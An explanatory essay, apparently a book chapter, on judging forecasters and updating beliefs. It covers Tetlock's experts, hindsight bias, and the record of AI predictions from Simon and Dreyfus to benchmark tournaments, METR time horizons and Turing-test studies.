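The complaint that the test was flawed is strongest for conditional forecasts. An economist might predict that the economy will grow if the government cuts tariffs. If the government doesn't cut them, the prediction remains untested. The complaint is much weaker if the government does cut tariffs, a recession follows, and the economist decides only afterwards that the cuts were too small to count.

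"Almost right" is a good defence when there is independent evidence of how close the result was. The Quebec vote was 50.6% to 49.4%. A narrow defeat is better evidence for deep divisions than a landslide would have been, so an expert who expected a vote to leave should not lower their confidence all the way to 0.50. The same margin is also evidence against the view that independence had no chance. Tetlock's experts often asked for credit for their own near misses, but almost none offered it to rivals. When he gave partial credit for near misses in scoring the forecasts, the hedgehogs caught up with the foxes only if the credit was implausibly generous.

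A forecaster who says "not yet" may well be right, but the defence gets weaker each year. Suppose someone is 50% sure of a theory that an event will happen within ten years, with each year equally likely, and otherwise expects it never to happen. Their confidence in the theory should fall to 33% after five years without the event, and to 9% after nine. A forecaster who never gave a time limit avoids this decline because they predicted very little.

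The claim that politics is unpredictable may be true, but if so, it was already true when the expert made the forecast, and the expert deserves no credit for successful forecasts either. Collins was amused that forecasters who were confident at the start of the study sounded like sceptics about forecasting in general by the end.

"The right mistake" is an argument about what to do. A government that prepares for a coup at a 20% risk may be wise even if no coup comes, since an unneeded precaution does less harm than being caught unprepared. That reasoning justifies the preparations, and perhaps a loud warning, but it doesn't justify telling people that the risk was 80%. Tetlock also adjusted the scores to allow for experts who preferred one kind of error to the other, and the hedgehogs still did worse.

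A single failed forecast could always be bad luck, because things with a 10% chance do happen. A longer record can show whether luck is a plausible explanation. If someone makes 20 unrelated forecasts, each with a true 90% chance of being right, the chance that 12 or fewer come true is about 1 in 2,400.

### Losing a commitment without noticing

People who use one of these defences know that their forecast failed. They can also escape a commitment without knowing it, by forgetting what they forecast. In 1972, before Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates. They reported in 1975 that the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they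 had given for events they thought had happened, and lower ones for events they thought had not. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*.

Tetlock found the same thing among his experts, and more of it among hedgehogs. The experts also remembered their rivals' forecasts as worse than they had been. Such memory errors can undo a reputational bet even when everyone is honest. Suppose the expert on Canada had said that a vote to stay had a probability of 0.2 if their own view was right, but now remembers saying 0.5. An expert who applies Bayes' rule perfectly to the remembered number will lower their confidence in that view from 0.80 to only 0.71, which is 21 points too high.

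People can also fail to keep a commitment by changing their opinion of the evidence. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment with 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that the penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied between students which method went with which result, so neither side had the better study overall. Students on both sides still thought the study that agreed with them was more convincing and better done, an effect known as *biased assimilation*.

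The students also reported that their views had become more extreme, although they had all read the same mixed evidence. This finding has held up less well. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues found that people again said their views had hardened, but directly comparing their attitudes before and after showed little sign of it.

Some suspicion of unwelcome evidence is reasonable. If a bathroom scale shows that a person has lost half their weight overnight, they should doubt the scale. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted this, and objected only to the students then treating the evidence as new support for the belief they had used to discount it. Doubts about a study can bring its likelihood ratio closer to 1, so that it counts for less, but they shouldn't push the ratio past 1, so that evidence against a belief counts in the belief's favour.

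Gershman argues that stubbornness about a failed prediction can come from rational updating, if a person has strong grounds for the main theory and can think of a plausible alternative explanation. It is therefore hard to tell from one reaction whether someone is biased, but easier when they have judged the same method twice. A critic is judging the relativity test by its result if they called its data clean before the run and call it carelessly prepared after the AI passes, without having found a leak.

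### Forecasting everyone else's reaction

Experts forecast other people's changes of mind as well as events. In 2013 Yudkowsky objected to the common forecast that some event will convince everyone that a certain claim is true, and that they will then share the forecaster's values and support the forecaster's policy. His first example was the hope that society would demand a huge programme against ageing once scientists had given an elderly mouse three more years of life. He expected a week of media fuss instead.

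His second example was the hope that, as AI grew more sophisticated, everyone would realise that real AI was coming and take its safety seriously. He predicted that most people would see no difference between the latest breakthrough and older ones such as Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov. People who already worried about robot overlords or thought humans were special would keep their views, though a few younger scientists might change their minds.

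Yudkowsky argued that the forecast depends on three steps, from the event to the belief, from the belief to the values, and from the values to the policy. If each step has a 70% chance of following from the one before, all three together have only a 34% chance. He also gave an example from economics. When the Federal Reserve created large amounts of money after the 2008 crisis, some people predicted runaway inflation, and Yudkowsky gave the worry some credence. Inflation stayed low. He and some economics bloggers changed their minds, but members of Congress kept asking about inflation as before.

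The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose writing had prompted the argument, disagreed, saying that people had foreseen every large economic effect of technology well in advance. He asked for counterexamples, and Yudkowsky suggested atomic weapons. Christiano thought this was an unusually good example for Yudkowsky's side, but noted that people who knew the field had understood the possibility for years, and that wartime secrecy had kept it from others. He expected AI researchers, and the leaders who listen to them, to see human-level AI coming at least a few years ahead and to try in good faith to limit the harm. He didn't expect them to foresee a sudden explosion of intelligence in particular.

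*Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* sets out a similar case for optimism, in which machines match people at one task after another, at an increasing pace, and each success shifts opinion. Leaders could then find the best experts by simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes. Today that rule would lead them to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and had left Google in 2023 to warn freely about AI. It would also lead them to Hassabis, another 2024 laureate, who acknowledges serious risks and leads one of the companies building AI. A leader who listened to both would learn that the danger deserves attention, but would still not know what to do about it.

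Yudkowsky was wrong that the public wouldn't notice. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In December 2022, just after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, 38% said it did. By the following summer the figure was 52%. It then barely changed, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, while the models improved a great deal. People seem to have reacted once, to a product they could use, rather than to each later advance. The surge of worry in September 2026 also followed a researcher's resignation rather than a new model.

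The polls don't show that the public came to share Yudkowsky's beliefs, since a person can be concerned about AI because of jobs, cheating or fake videos. Surveys of researchers separate the steps better. The research group AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task. The combined forecast was 2060 in its 2022 survey and 2047 a year later, an unusually large change. But in both surveys, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Researchers had changed their minds about how soon AI would come but not about how dangerous it would be, which is the gap Yudkowsky had predicted between the first step and the second.

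Knowing more about AI doesn't reliably close that gap. In surveys Pew published in 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yudkowsky now prefers an international halt to building more powerful AI, but governments have not adopted one.

Christiano was arguably right that there would be warning. Researchers and governments were discussing human-level AI in public years before most of them expected it, and Britain hosted an international summit on the risks in 2023. People can disagree about whether those efforts were serious enough to count as good faith. They can also disagree about how many converts would have refuted Yudkowsky, because neither man gave a number in 2013. Yudkowsky made one clearer prediction in the same discussion. He conceded that a machine passing even a restricted Turing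 test, in which it has to pass for human in conversation, might cause a public uproar, but he wasn't sure that anything significant of that kind would happen before the end of the world.

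## Confident predictions about AI that proved wrong

Tetlock's experts forecast politics and economics, but people have also been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and enough of their deadlines have passed to check the predictions. Several of the field's founders expected far more progress within a few decades than occurred, while most forecasters in the 2020s have expected too little. These predictions are about what AI can do, so a chess program's win can refute one whether or not winning takes intelligence.

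### Herbert Simon's ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, told a meeting of operations researchers that there were already machines that think, learn and create. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

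None of these predictions had come true by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess thirty years later, in 1997, but it never held the world title.

It is harder to say when Simon's prediction about a theorem came true, because he didn't specify what would count as important or as discovery. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to check the many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem, but they had devised the argument themselves. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been unsolved since the 1930s, though few people outside the subject had heard of it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified it the next day. Nobody doubts the importance of this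 result, but Bernhard Riemann had stated the hypothesis in 1859, and Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. Simon's prediction came true 29 years late if the Robbins conjecture counts, and 59 years late if it took the Riemann hypothesis. A strict reader could say that it is still unfulfilled, because people had proposed all of these theorems before computers helped prove them.

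There is no clear date when the prediction about music came true either. At a concert in Oregon in 1997, an audience heard three pieces in the style of Bach and took the one by David Cope's computer program for the real Bach. But Simon's prediction was about critics, who have never agreed on the merits of music composed by machines. The prediction about psychology has failed. Psychologists build computer models, but they still state most of their theories in words.

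I. J. Good, the statistician who described the device of imaginary results, guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation."

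Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy and found more disagreement among them than is usually reported. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had opened his lecture by saying he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait.

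### Hubert Dreyfus loses a game of chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known sceptic of those years, wrote a report for the RAND Corporation in 1965 called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". With two years left on Simon's deadline, he observed that no program could play even amateur chess, and he described how a ten-year-old beginner had beaten one. He expected AI to keep following the same pattern of early success, then grand promises, then unexpected difficulty.

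In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and AI researchers were delighted. Dreyfus had been describing the programs of 1965, and what he wrote about amateur chess was true then but false two years later. He later insisted that he had never called better programs impossible, but people still retell the game as the refutation of a man who said that computers would never play chess.

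His general conclusion was a worse prediction than anything he said about chess. He suggested that computers might be close to the limit of what they could do, and that researchers would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. Deep Blue was a digital computer, and today's language models also run on digital computers.

Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he thought its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also noticed that some of the confusion comes from Dreyfus's wording. Dreyfus often wrote that a task was impossible for "a digital computer" when other passages show he meant a computer running the hand-written symbolic rules of the day. Taken literally, those predictions have done badly, but the narrower claim about hand-written rules has done rather well, since the systems that finally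 coped with ambiguous language learned from examples instead.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had similar doubts but expressed them more carefully. He said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, one in which no single component has an easily described job. That description fits modern neural networks fairly well. Two years later he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. His scepticism has held up better than Dreyfus's because he doubted the methods of the time but expected new ones.

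### Yann LeCun's table

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that people learn most of what they know about the physical world by living in it. For example, they learn that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became.

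By the end of the year OpenAI had released GPT-3.5, which had learned from text and could answer the question correctly. Its training text ended in 2021, before the interview, so it couldn't have learned the answer there. People often write about spilled coffee and bumped desks, and a model can learn a regularity from such examples even if LeCun was right that no author had explained what happens to things on tables.

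LeCun used the table example to support a broader claim, that training on text alone won't produce human-level intelligence. One correct answer doesn't refute that claim. The leading models are no longer a clean test of it either, because their developers now also train them on images and other data. LeCun still holds the claim and has left Meta to build systems that learn from more than text.

He could have avoided the embarrassment by giving no example. Someone who says only that text lacks "grounding" has predicted nothing that a user can quickly check. So collections of failed predictions tend to leave out people who were vague, although they may have been just as wrong as those who were specific.

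### What gets onto a list of failed predictions

Some forecasts on these lists may have claimed less than they appear to. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. The forecast was still too optimistic, but it isn't clear that he was predicting a machine with human-level general intelligence.

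In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot named Shakey as almost ready to explore the moon, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had agreed with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find for that dates from 1981, so we can't be sure what Minsky expected in 1970.

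Sceptics are also sometimes credited with failed predictions they didn't make. One compiler of wrong predictions included the librarian Mortimer Taube's 1960 statement that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football", but marked the entry as a mistake after a reader supplied the context. Taube had meant that a machine can't experience a game as a player does, not that it would choose bad moves. His claim was about what counts as playing, so a machine beating a grandmaster couldn't disprove it.

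Even a list of accurate quotations can mislead if someone has picked them for being memorable. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. Among the failures was Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Another was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. (Hinton added that it might take ten, which people rarely quote.)

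The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, grades every prediction it has published. Of 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. This record is fairer than a list of the most publicized forecasts, though the forecasters chose the questions and graded themselves. The forecasts also lack probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters were overconfident. Getting 33 of 69 right would be a good result for someone who was 50% sure of each forecast, but a poor one for someone who was 90% sure.

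Collections of forecasts about human-level AI can also be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser examined one with 65 entries and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews. People with different contacts might have collected different forecasts. He declined to draw strong conclusions from the pattern.

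A prediction that AI will never do something can be proved wrong but not confirmed, because it stays open until a machine does the thing. All the settled predictions of this kind are therefore wrong, and would be even if sceptics had excellent judgement.

Adding a date makes the comparison fairer. Suppose someone had predicted every November from 1957 to 1996 that no computer would beat the world chess champion in the next ten years. They would have been right the first thirty times and wrong the last ten, during the only decade when the answer was of much use. That is a success rate of 75%, which they could have achieved without knowing anything about computers.

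### A forecast that a single day turned around

The way to avoid a bad list of predictions is to choose the questions first, collect probabilities and score all the answers. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, began doing this in August 2021. His group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI score on each of four benchmarks, or standard tests, in June of each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, on which the best model at the time scored 6.9%.

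The forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. Steinhardt (2022) says in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress was much faster than predicted. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the best model reached 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given 90% probability. Progress was slightly faster than they expected in recognising video, but slower in resisting images designed to fool a model, where the result was 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%.

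Low pay may explain some of this, since prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt also paid around $2,500 to a group of forecasters with an excellent record, who gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would pass 50.3% by 2026.

The MATH result depended heavily on timing. Google released Minerva, the model that raised the best score from about 7% to 50%, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If Google had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and people might now cite it as an example of hype, even though the forecasters' underlying view of AI would have been just as wrong. When progress comes in jumps, it takes several years of scores, rather than a single deadline, to tell whether someone expected too much or too little.

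Those later scores also exceeded the forecasts. In 2021 the forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach about 52% by the middle of 2025. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the answer at the start of 2025 was 94.8%.

The mistaken prediction had a reasonable basis. When researchers introduced MATH in 2021, they pointed out that scores rose very slowly as models grew, so size alone wouldn't be enough and better methods would be needed. They were right. Minerva was trained on a large amount of mathematical text and worked through problems step by step. But the better methods came sooner than people expected. Dreyfus had similarly been right that the methods of his day were inadequate, but wrong about what machines would be able to do.

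Forecasters did better after the first surprise. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports on predictions he had registered for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither was far from what he expected. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. He also revised his opinion of AI experts. A year earlier, he had thought them worse than professional forecasters based on hallway conversations, but they did fairly well when they had to write down probabilities with some money at stake.

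### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and the others "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting world events. By the middle of 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were in, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to do:

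| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four such surprises in a row are harder to attribute to bad luck than one, but the results are far from independent. The same few companies improved the same kind of model, and anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was bound to be surprised by all four. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', a likelihood ratio of around 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI. Each result alone has a likelihood ratio between about 2 and 4, and the combined ratio is probably closer to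 that than to 65.

The same people expected too much of climate technology, so a general lack of imagination doesn't explain their errors about AI either. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

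In both groups, individual members did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't occur. They would have done worse on the MATH benchmark in 2021, when both the current score and the recent trend suggested slow progress.

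The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. These scores are therefore little help in deciding whose views on the distant future to trust.

### The scores for 2025 and 2026

Experts and superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about the *time horizon* that METR measures. This is the length of software task that a model completes with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest time horizon was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model, at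 about four hours.

Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed eighteen months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd thought he was being bold when he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% in September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% a year before that date. Most superforecasters had expected less than 60% on the hard version even in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About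 the Future of AI Research*.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he predicted a pace between the old trend and the new one in case the speedup didn't last. He also misjudged gains in scores. On an exponential trend, doubling from 2% to 4% is as big a step as doubling from 10% to 20%, although it looks like almost nothing on a chart.

The largest error concerned mathematics. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, so the median was 28 years too late. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was closer, at December 2035, although the question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. In *The Longitudinal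 Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. When Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Some forecasts of AI progress were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI starts to automate its own development, predicted that the best model would score 85% by the middle of that year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best score rose only from about 72% to 74.5%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, concluded that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the pace described. That figure is an average by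 category, chosen because nearly half of the predictions are about computing power. A plain average over every prediction gives 75%. Todd reports that by October the estimate was between 70% and 90%.

Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they promised in six months took six to eighteen. Dismissing everything they said as salesmanship would have been a bigger mistake than believing them and adding a year.

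A survey of 421 people produced errors in both directions at once. They were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% |
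| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 have so far predicted benchmark scores a year ahead about as accurately as people who expected it later. The two groups may disagree less about the scores than about what those scores imply for the rest of the economy.

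Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks AI benchmarks have misled people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), he compared forecasts based on METR's time horizon with data on how AI performs inside the companies that make it. On real internal tasks, models succeeded 80% of the time only when the work would take a person about nine minutes at Google, or sixteen at OpenAI after Naam's adjustments. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks implied tasks more than thirty times as long, and the *AI 2027* scenario more than a hundred times. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

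His numbers are strong evidence against reading "a four-hour time horizon" as "can do half a day of anybody's job". They are weaker evidence that the forecasters were wrong about METR's benchmark, which is what many of them were forecasting. METR had warned that a specialist might finish its tasks in as little as a tenth of the stated time, and *AI 2027* had allowed for a gap between tests and real work. Todd and Naam can both be right, because AI has beaten most forecasts of its test scores and those scores have overstated what it can do unsupervised at work.

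### How much to trust the next doubt

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied five cases, including Dreyfus's report. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models do better than expert judgement, and that predictions of every kind should express more uncertainty. The scores since then mostly support these conclusions.

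The record of failed predictions should make both confident sceptics and confident enthusiasts about AI less sure, which is different from expecting faster progress. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will acquire some ability within two years. After considering how often forecasters have misjudged the pace, the reader decides there is a 30% chance that their method of estimating is badly off, in which case they would put the chance at 40%. Their overall estimate should be 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 16%. By the same reasoning, a reader who began at 95%, and would say 60% if their method were badly off, should come down to about 85%.

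The record of past predictions is of limited help in judging whether the next ones will be too optimistic or too pessimistic, because the direction of the error has changed. By 2016 many people had concluded from the 1960s that AI forecasts were usually too optimistic and that they should discount current ones. Muehlhauser began his study partly to examine that view. Anyone who applied this discount to forecasts for the next ten years would have been badly wrong. The opposite rule, that AI always arrives sooner than people think, rests on about five years of scores, mostly from tests that a computer can mark, and a slowdown could prove it just as wrong.

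A claim that AI will never do something deserves more suspicion than a claim that it won't do it soon, because "never" needs an argument that covers every method anyone might invent. Dreyfus and LeCun each argued only about a particular method or source of data. Some mathematical arguments are that general. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and no better model will change that. But people often stretch a theorem too far, and an argument against machine intelligence fails if it would also rule out human intelligence. Gödel proved that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and Taube argued from this incompleteness theorem that machines could not be intelligent. Muehlhauser replies that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so it is hard to see why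 a machine couldn't be.

Doubts about a date or a method have a much better record, so Dreyfus's loss to a chess program is not enough reason to dismiss a new one. People who doubted Simon's ten-year forecast were right, as were those who doubted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and those who said in 2021 that bigger models alone would not master MATH. Judging such a doubt requires examining the reasons for it, which takes work. Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on AI in the 1960s, mostly talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't be sure, because he already knew what had happened.

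## Tests that AI passed without settling whether it is intelligent

Anyone can score a forecast about what AI will do once its date arrives, but it is harder to score a conditional judgement about what passing a test would show. Suppose someone believes that only a general intelligence could beat everyone at chess, and then a machine does it. They can conclude that the machine has general intelligence, or that chess never required it. Either conclusion is logically possible, but people who had considered a test important have usually chosen the second.

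### Chess

Douglas Hofstadter made that judgement about chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and moods as well. If someone offered it a game, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He believed real intelligence depended on the ability to step back from a task and see it as a whole, and that nobody could confine a program with this ability to a single game.

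He had some evidence for this. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that chess masters don't look much further ahead than weaker players, but see a position as a few meaningful groups of pieces. Hofstadter had also noticed that people kept promising a computer champion within ten years, and that after ten years the champion still seemed more than ten years away.

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second on specially built chips and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It couldn't play other games, such as draughts.

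Hofstadter had reached his verdict fifteen months earlier, after Deep Blue won one game of its first match against Kasparov, which Kasparov went on to win. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* in February 1996 that he used to think chess required thought, and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

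This was a reasonable change of mind. Deep Blue's engineers knew that it could only play chess. Once people had that information, the win gave them no further evidence about whether the machine had general intelligence, only about how well it played chess.

But Hofstadter's sense of what needs a whole mind had been wrong about chess, so he also had reason to trust it less about everything else. In the same book he had written that a program able to compose like Chopin or Bach would have to wander the world and feel its way through life. David Cope's program had done neither, yet its imitation Bach fooled the audience in Oregon in 1997. The program troubled Hofstadter much more than Deep Blue had.

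He didn't change his mind about AI as a whole until much later. In June 2022 he was still unimpressed, and wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 had given October 2016 as the date when Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. A year later he told the game designer Amy Jo Kim that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to take centuries to rival people, and had never imagined that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He now feared that AI would soon be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. No single test persuaded him. He feared where AI was heading but did not accept that it was already his equal, and that July he complained in an essay in *The Atlantic* that GPT-4's imitation of his writing sounded nothing like him.

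Kasparov suspected that a human player had helped Deep Blue in the second game, and IBM encouraged the suspicion by refusing a rematch and retiring the machine. Nobody has produced evidence of such help, and within a decade ordinary computers were beating champions. Kasparov may also have overestimated Deep Blue. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), a bug made it play a random move near the end of the first game, and Kasparov's team took the move as a sign that the machine had calculated very far ahead.

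### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing introduced the Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 a computer would do well enough that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He also predicted that by then people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted" (quoted in Rapaport 2025, *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*).

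Turing considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss, and offered the imitation game as a replacement for it. He never claimed that passing would prove that a machine thinks. Later writers added the claim that anything that passes can think, or is intelligent, which Rapaport calls the traditional view.

The first machines to do well at Turing's imitation game did so by lowering the questioner's expectations. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges at the Royal Society in London that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its flawed English and the gaps in its knowledge.

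Language models did not pass at first. In a public test that researchers at the University of California San Diego ran in 2023, GPT-4 passed for human in 41% of its games and GPT-3.5 in 14%, according to Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing*. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's own words into questions, passed in 27%, and real people passed in only 63%. Cameron Jones, who ran the test, explained that players expected the models to be good and so became suspicious of everyone.

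Jones and his colleague Benjamin Bergen ran a stricter version for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 284 students and online workers. In each game, a questioner held two typed conversations side by side for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decided which was the person. A questioner guessing at random would choose the machine half the time. Some models received a *persona prompt*, an instruction to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

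| | Chosen as the human | Questioner was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

When GPT-4.5 was prompted to adopt a persona, questioners picked it as the human over the actual person almost three times out of four. Turing's first prediction was that questioners would make the right identification no more than 70% of the time. That came true about 25 years late, and GPT-4.5 would have met the limit even without the persona.

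The same table shows why few researchers took this as proof of intelligence. GPT-4.5's success rate doubled when Jones and Bergen told it to adopt a persona and use slang, but it was the same model, with no comparable gain in knowledge or reasoning. ELIZA, a sixty-year-old script that nobody thinks is intelligent, fell only seven points short of Turing's limit and did slightly better than GPT-4o. Most questioners relied on small talk, which a model can learn to imitate from many examples. Still, ELIZA never came close to 73%, so the result is strong evidence that GPT-4.5 could hold a short, convincing conversation, and much weaker evidence about anything else.

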